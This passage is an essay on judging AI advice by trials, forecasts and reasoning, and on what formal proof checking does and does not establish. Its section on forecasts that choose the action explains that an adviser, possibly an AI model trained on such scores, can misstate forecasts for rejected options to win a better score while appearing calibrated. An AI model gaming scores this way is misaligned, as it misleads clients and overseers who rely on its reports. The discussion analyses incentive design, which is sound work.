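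The two kinds of owner had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker performers tended to choose generic suggestions like cutting prices and advertising more. The stronger ones found changes that suited their business, like another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. An adviser that looks useless on average can therefore harm some people and possibly help others, which is consistent with the range in the perfect trial.

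Newer trials suggest that people like AI advice and often follow it, but there is less evidence that it improves their lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the first group said they had followed the advice. About 60% of the control group said the same, and the groups showed no lasting difference in well-being. A single conversation is a weak test, and the model dates from 2024.

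In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues reported an experiment about a decision to donate. Participants found AI advisers more rational and trustworthy than human ones, and also more sycophantic. But people who talked to an AI adviser, a human or nobody all made similar donations.

### When the forecast chooses the action

Instead of running a trial, a client could ask an adviser to forecast how each option would turn out, then choose the option with the best forecast and score that forecast against the result. But the adviser can then influence which forecast gets scored.

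Suppose the adviser knows that option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 10% of the time. The client uses the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Adviser's forecasts | Client chooses | Chance of success | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

The adviser gets a much better score by lying about A so that the client chooses B, where failure is easier to predict. The client never tries A, so never discovers the lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that nobody can check the forecasts for rejected options, because they become counterfactuals.

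If the adviser does this with many clients, the record will look perfectly calibrated, since B succeeds 10% of the time, as the adviser said. An AI model trained on such scores could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Switching to another common score wouldn't necessarily help. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that the problem affects every symmetric scoring rule. Symmetric rules, including Brier's, treat success and failure as mirror images.

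Chen, Kash and colleagues found a remedy, which they develop further in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. The client has to give every option some chance of being chosen, and then divide the score by the chance of the option that was picked. Suppose the client commits to choosing the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the adviser is honest, the expected loss is

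0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33

The chances cancel out, as in inverse-probability weighting, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the client towards B. Reporting A as 5% now raises the expected loss to about 0.63, because the client will sometimes try A and the bad forecast will then incur a large loss.

To keep the adviser honest, the client must sometimes choose the worse option, which lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%. Choosing B only one time in 1,000 would barely lower it, but the score would be multiplied by 1,000 whenever B was chosen. If B then succeeded, an honest adviser would lose 810 points instead of 0.81. The client also has to keep the promise to choose at random. Few patients would let a random draw commit them to an operation their surgeon considers worse, and an adviser who expects the client to back out has less reason to be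 honest.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an adviser who recommends one option and forecasts its result. The client always follows the recommendation and never picks an option at random. They prove that payments can encourage the adviser to be honest about which option is best and about its expected value to the client, but about nothing else. Payments that do this amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's project.

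For example, suppose a share pays $1 if the project succeeds. The adviser recommends an option and states its chance of success, then a computer draws a random price between $0 and $1. The adviser buys a share if the price is below the stated chance. An adviser who overstates the chance will sometimes pay more than the share is worth, and one who understates it will sometimes miss a bargain. An honest adviser expects to make 18 cents by recommending A and half a cent by recommending B. Apart from scale, this rule is the Brier score with a bonus point for each success, so an adviser can no longer score well by recommending an option that is almost sure to fail and predicting its failure.

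An investment that is certain to pay $50 has the same expected value as one that pays $100 or nothing on a coin toss. A client may care very much about the difference, but can't reward the adviser for revealing it without weakening the incentive to recommend the best option. The client also learns nothing reliable about the options the adviser rejected.

These results assume that the adviser has no other stake in the decision, unlike a broker who earns a commission. Boutilier designed payments that compensate for one, but the client has to know what the stake is.

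### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

A client could also ignore the result and ask whether the adviser considered the right facts and drew sensible conclusions. Judging advice this way avoids rewarding luck. People do notice some bad reasoning. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants rarely adopted moral advice from an AI system if it came with a poor justification. But a reviewer usually sees only what the adviser wrote down.

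*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI advice at two clinics in Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after reading comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. This let the researchers compare plans with and without AI advice for the same patient, which an ordinary trial can't do. They couldn't compare outcomes, because nobody carried out either plan.

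University doctors who only read the notes preferred the plans revised with AI, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory test results were mixed. The AI's comments led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for other conditions. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that people who review notes mainly judge whether they are consistent, and can't see what the health worker failed to ask or record. Similarly, a proof assistant's kernel checks whether a proof follows from its premises, but takes the premises as given.

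The health workers weren't much better at judging the advice. They overwhelmingly called it helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But they were only slightly better than chance at picking the suggestions that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger trial in Kenya that tracked patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 clinicians an AI tool that checked their work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, with about 4,700 patients in each group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure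 by 23%, with a range of uncertainty from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

The better notes may therefore reflect slightly better care, but failures were too rare in the trial to be sure. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), relied on physicians' ratings and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Someone who read only that study would probably have expected a clearer benefit for patients.

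### Decisions that happen only once

The woman who moved for a job can't test her decision with a trial. She can use Holland's scientific solution and ask people who made a similar move, but she has to decide who counts as similar. People her age, people in her profession and people who moved to the same city may each give her a different answer.

Some decisions allow a trial run. A person with migraines can alternate between two drugs and compare the results, if the timing doesn't matter and the first drug has worn off before the second one starts. The woman could have rented a room in the new city for a month, though she might have learned little about what her second year there would be like.

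People who are undecided about a big decision can also randomize it. In an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, people who couldn't decide about a major change, such as quitting a job, used a coin toss on a website to help them decide. Those whose toss came up in favor of the change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier than those whose toss came up against it. This is evidence that undecided people are too cautious on average, but it doesn't show that any particular person should quit.

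### Who decides what a good outcome is?

Even a large trial can leave people disagreeing about whether the advice was good. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a trial covering more than 10,000 visits at a Chinese hospital, in which randomly chosen patients were given access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to AI developers' fear of legal liability.

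Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer reduced the share who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Patients with access were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's instructions. Some of the missing prescriptions were probably for unnecessary antibiotics, but others may have been for medicine that patients needed, and the researchers don't claim to know whether patients were better off overall. A larger trial could measure each effect more precisely, but somebody would still have to decide how many extra tests are acceptable to avoid one unnecessary prescription.

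## What does checking the mathematics in an argument gain?

A hospital manager who recommends a chatbot has to reason from its effects to a decision, and a kernel can check the deductive part of that reasoning. To separate that part from the rest, the author writes each factual or moral assumption as an explicit premise, proves the conclusion from the premises, and reports only that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. No proof can establish how many extra medical tests are worth one avoided prescription, so the argument has to include an answer as a premise.

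### Premises in plain sight

Suppose someone argues that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, because a charge would reduce traffic and less traffic would mean cleaner air. The argument also needs a moral premise, that the city should introduce the charge if it would clean the air. In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
theorem city_should_charge
  (Charge LessTraffic CleanerAir ShouldCharge : Prop)
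  (h1 : Charge → LessTraffic)
  (h2 : LessTraffic → CleanerAir)
  (h3 : (Charge → CleanerAir) → ShouldCharge) :
  ShouldCharge :=
  h3 (fun c => h2 (h1 c))
```

The premises h1, h2 and h3 are hypotheses in the theorem's statement. The last line is the proof, which joins h1 to h2 and passes the result to h3. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. A traffic engineer might dispute h1, while someone worried about poor commuters might accept both factual premises but dispute h3.

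The author could instead declare the three premises as axioms earlier in the file. The statement would then shrink to `theorem city_should_charge : ShouldCharge`, which looks unconditional. A reader would see the premises only by using Lean to list the axioms.

In one proof from *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022), the assumptions that three physical constants are positive apply to the whole file, so they don't appear in the theorem's statement. Definitions can also contain premises. The paper's proof of Boyle's law is about any `ideal_gas`, and a reader has to look up that definition to find that it includes the ideal gas law.

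### Adding up the doubts

A valid proof doesn't make its premises any more certain. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed how much of their uncertainty can reach the conclusion. Call the uncertainty of a claim the probability that it is false. In a valid argument,

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

If the mathematics in an argument is correct, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the premises' individual chances of being false. Five premises that are each 95% certain therefore guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 75% certain.

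| Premises, each 95% certain | Certainty guaranteed for the conclusion | Chance that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

The middle column is a minimum, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad. A congestion charge, for example, might be a good idea because it pays for buses. Finding a premise that the proof doesn't need also helps, because removing one of the five raises the minimum to 80%.

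If the premises contradict each other, at least one must be false, so their uncertainties add up to at least 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. Someone who hasn't noticed the contradiction may still be 95% sure of each. A famous argument had this problem for over forty years.

### A contradiction in Gödel's axioms

Kurt Gödel wrote down an argument for the existence of God in 1970. Its basic notion, which he left undefined, is that of a "positive" property. A God-like being is one that has every positive property. Three of his axioms are:

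- Either a property or its opposite is positive, but not both.
- Any property that necessarily follows from a positive property is also positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

He also defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies all the thing's properties. A thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence.

In 2013 an automated theorem prover called Leo-II derived a contradiction from these axioms and definitions. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report that the contradiction had gone unnoticed since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s, and that it took them a long time to understand the program's proof. The idea is fairly simple. A property that nothing can have, such as being different from itself, implies every property, because there is never a counterexample.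 Gödel's definition therefore makes it an essence of everything. But nothing can have it, so nothing exists necessarily. Necessary existence is then also a property that nothing can have, and so implies every property and its opposite. Since necessary existence is positive, all of those must be positive too, which the first axiom forbids.

Adding one clause, which requires an essence to be a property that the thing actually has, repairs the argument. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) explain in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that Dana Scott had added this clause to his version without knowing about the contradiction. Gödel's earlier notes also contain the clause.

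With the clause added, a proof assistant accepts the argument, and experiments show which assumptions it uses. It needs only the principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible, not the stronger logic of possibility and necessity that Gödel assumed. It also needs a footnote that extends one of the axioms, that two positive properties combined make a positive property, to any number of properties. In *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026), Benzmüller proves that without this extension or a substitute for it, all the axioms can hold in a world with infinitely many individuals, none of them God-like.

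The repaired axioms also imply that everything true is necessarily true. Anyone who thinks it might have rained yesterday, although it didn't, has to reject at least one of them. Odifreddi and Gomes had claimed that no argument of this kind can avoid this result. Benzmüller refuted this claim with a model that has two possible worlds and one individual. A property counts as positive in a world if the individual has it there. The individual is then God-like in both worlds, but some claims are true in only one. The result that everything true is necessarily true comes from a separate axiom, that a positive property is positive in every possible world.

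### Premises nobody had written down

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. His argument is roughly that anyone who acts for a purpose considers that purpose good. Agents need freedom and well-being for any purpose, so they must consider those good too. Each agent must therefore claim a right to them, and the same reasoning applies to every other agent.

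Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote this argument in Isabelle and found that it needed premises Gewirth hadn't stated. One is that something ought to happen if it is possible and an agent must regard it as good. Another is that somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state can't come about. They also had to change the principle that "ought" implies "can". In their version, if something ought to happen, it ought to be possible.

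The first addition is probably the most important, because the argument has to get from what an agent values to what ought to happen. A critic may well deny that anyone can do this, and now has an exact sentence to reject. The premise about interference is also odd, since an illness can make well-being impossible without anybody interfering.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller showed that their axioms are consistent by having a program find a model of them. The model contains only one individual, so it doesn't show that the axioms remain consistent if we add that there are two agents with competing purposes. They don't defend Gewirth's theory, and they entered the premises as axioms, so their final theorem is that every agent has the right, without the premises as conditions.

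Scientific derivations leave out premises too. Bobbin and colleagues formalized Langmuir's model of how gas molecules stick to a surface. At equilibrium, molecules land on the surface as fast as they leave, so the share of surface sites they occupy is Kp / (1 + Kp), where p is the pressure and K is a constant. To prove this in Lean, the researchers had to add three conditions requiring certain quantities to be nonzero. These conditions hold for an ordinary surface, but the usual derivation doesn't mention them.

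Brunauer, Emmett and Teller published a second theory in 1938, which allows several layers of molecules. One step equates a constant with the pressure at which the gas condenses. Bobbin and colleagues had trouble making the original reasoning for this step work, so they took the step as a premise. Readers can now see that the final formula depends on it.

Formalizing the work didn't prevent an error in the written paper. The team's first submitted manuscript had the wrong symbol in one equation. Neither the team nor the reviewers noticed it, and someone who had read the paper online pointed it out.

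### A false theorem in particle physics

In the cases above, the researchers could repair the argument or add what was missing. But Joseph Tooby-Smith found a false theorem in a widely cited 2006 paper. He was adding standard results to Physlib, a Lean library for physics formerly called PhysLean, and chose the paper because he expected it to be easy to formalize and probably correct.

The paper is about the two-Higgs-doublet model, which adds a second set of Higgs fields to the standard theory of particle physics. The model is stable only if its potential energy can't fall without limit. For fields of overall size K whose relative arrangement is given by three numbers k = (k₁, k₂, k₃), the energy is

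V = K × J₂(k) + K² × J₄(k)

J₂ and J₄ are functions of k that also depend on the model's parameters, and k can be any point at most 1 from the origin. The 2006 paper claimed that the model is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This condition ensures that the energy has a lower limit for each k. For example, when J₄ is positive and J₂ is negative, the limit is −J₂² / (4J₄). But stability requires a single lower limit that works for every k.

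Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, proved that the published condition isn't enough to guarantee stability. The counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², meets the condition. With k₁ = cos t, k₂ = −sin t and k₃ = 0, the lowest possible energy is about −100 at t = 0.1 and about −10,000 at t = 0.01, and it falls without limit as t approaches 0.

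The mistake was to treat "for every k there is a limit" as if it meant "there is one limit that works for every k". People make the same mistake in ordinary arguments. For example, every employee may have a day when they can meet, even if there is no day when all of them can.

Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work, because it concerns only models on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler test that it doesn't affect. He believes this is the first serious error that formalization has exposed in a physics paper, and he worries that there are many more, since this was one of the first papers anyone tried to formalize. That is a reason to check more papers, but one error in a handful of attempts is too little evidence to estimate how common such errors are. The proof also doesn't show whether nature has a second set of Higgs fields.

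### Laws with exceptions

Legal rules need a different kind of logic because a statute often gives a general rule and then lists exceptions. One more fact about a family can cancel its right to a benefit, whereas in ordinary logic extra premises never cancel a conclusion. Merigoux and colleagues designed the programming language Catala for such rules. Programmers and lawyers work through a statute together and place the code beside the legal text. In Catala, when an exception applies, it replaces the general rule, and the program reports an error if two conflicting definitions apply at once.

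*Catala* (2021) describes a version of the French family benefits rules, written in the Catala language, that takes about 1,500 lines including the legal text. The team used a proof assistant to prove that the most delicate step in translating Catala programs into a simpler language preserves their meaning. The proof took one person about a month. While working on it, the team discovered that the theorem they had planned to prove was false, so they had to find a weaker one. The proof leaves out some features of the language, and people compared the verified translation with the one in the real compiler by eye.

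*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) reports that France's tax code has about 3,500 pages and that the tax authority's program for it is written in a language from 1990. Researchers worked out exactly what programs in that language mean and wrote a new compiler for it, partly so that people can eventually prove the program correct.

Somebody still has to compare the code with the law. Catala's designers deliberately reversed one inequality in a Catala version of a section of the US tax code, then showed it to 18 law students. After a short introduction and a discussion, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The designers found this very encouraging for people with no programming experience and two hours of training. The result still gives reason for caution about relying on such certification,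 though these were French students reading an unfamiliar American law. *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a tool for testing Catala programs, warns that such programs can still contain bugs.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. The paper reported that in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, growth averaged roughly 3% to 4% a year when government debt was below 90% of national income, and −0.1% when debt was higher. Politicians cited the result as a reason to cut spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce it and asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet. In 2013 he, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a critique that put average growth in high-debt years at 2.2%.

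The original figure was the average of seven numbers, one for each country with high-debt years in the calculation: Greece 2.9, Ireland 2.4, Italy 1.0, Japan 0.7, New Zealand −7.9, Britain 2.4 and the United States −2.0. The table shows the corrections applied one after another.

| Correction | Average growth with high debt | Would a formal check have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1% | |
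| Change New Zealand's figure from −7.9 to −7.6, fixing a copying error | 0.0% | Only if the proof started from the original data |
| Include five countries that the spreadsheet formula had skipped, which adds Belgium at 2.6 | 0.3% | Yes, if the statement required an average over all 20 countries |
| Restore missing early years, which changes New Zealand to 2.6 and adds Australia at 3.8 and Canada at 3.0 | 1.9% | No |
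| Give every year equal weight instead of every country | 2.2% | No |

Correcting the skipped rows, the best-known error, raises the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. The missing years had a much larger effect when combined with the weighting. Without them, New Zealand's figure came from a single bad year, 1951, which counted as much as 19 years of British growth.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error. They said their data still had gaps when they wrote the paper, and they defended their weighting, which stops a country with a long period of high debt from dominating the average. Economists can reasonably disagree about the weighting. A kernel would accept a correct calculation with either weighting and either set of years. If the theorem had listed the years as a hypothesis, a reader could have noticed that New Zealand's data began late, but would still have had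 to realize that this mattered.

A formal check would have missed even the skipped rows if the formal statement had copied the spreadsheet's faulty range. A much simpler safeguard, such as a cell that counts the countries in the average, could also have exposed the error. None of the corrections shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth leads to debt, which a government deciding on spending cuts needs to know.

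### How a checked argument can mislead

People may give a checked conclusion more credit than its premises deserve. In 2013, the year Leo-II found the contradiction, the blog Why Evolution Is True ran a post titled *Two Germans with a MacBook prove that God exists*. The researchers had verified only that the conclusion of Scott's version of Gödel's argument follows from its axioms. A passage in the post describes axioms as assumptions that nobody can prove, then concludes that they can be proven because they can be written as equations.

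*Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes building artificial general intelligence that reasons about ethics deductively, and cites the Isabelle proof of Gewirth's argument in support. It argues that if we accept Gewirth's argument, his principle binds any human or machine that acts with purpose and reasons rationally. But the proof also depends on the premises that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added, and a machine could reject one of those without contradicting itself.

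Another risk is that an author changes a premise to suit the formal language, as happened in the congestion-charge theorem. In Lean, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the city has no charge, h1 is therefore true whatever a charge would do to traffic. The claim that a charge leads to cleaner air is true for the same reason, so h3 alone implies that the city should introduce one. The kernel still accepts the theorem. A better version would compare pollution levels with and without a charge, like the two potential outcomes in a medical trial. Benzmüller similarly warns that leaving possibility and necessity out of Gödel's argument may replace it with "a more manageable substitute".

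An author can also add premises until the proof works. Kang and Kim point out that people can prove any statement if they may choose the axioms after choosing the statement. The easiest way is to make the conclusion an axiom. One of Benzmüller's simplified versions of Gödel's argument comes close to this. It is valid and consistent, but as he acknowledges, its single axiom in effect assumes that a God-like being exists.

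Finally, people may put their effort into checking a part of the argument that nobody doubted. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system for checking whether a patent covers a product. A machine-learning model scores how well the product matches each element of the patent, and Lean certifies a weighted average of the scores. Koomullil, who works for the company Ascendr, compares this to a verified calculator, whose user is still responsible for the numbers entered. The system's other analyses, such as whether a company is free to sell a product, are supported only by informal arguments, and the one worked example uses an invented patent claim.

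A product normally infringes a patent only if it has every element the patent claims, so one wrong score can change whether the product is found to infringe. Lawyers are far more likely to argue about whether a particular part matches the patent's wording than about the average score.

Adams's reasoning gives a rough way to decide when a formal proof is worth the work, if we count "the reasoning contains no mistake" as one more premise. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake and the uncertainties of the other premises add up to 40%, a formal proof raises the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability from 55% to about 60%. Testing the weakest premise might do more good for the same effort. In the 2006 Higgs paper, by contrast, the theorem was pure mathematics, so nearly all the doubt was about the reasoning, which did contain a mistake.
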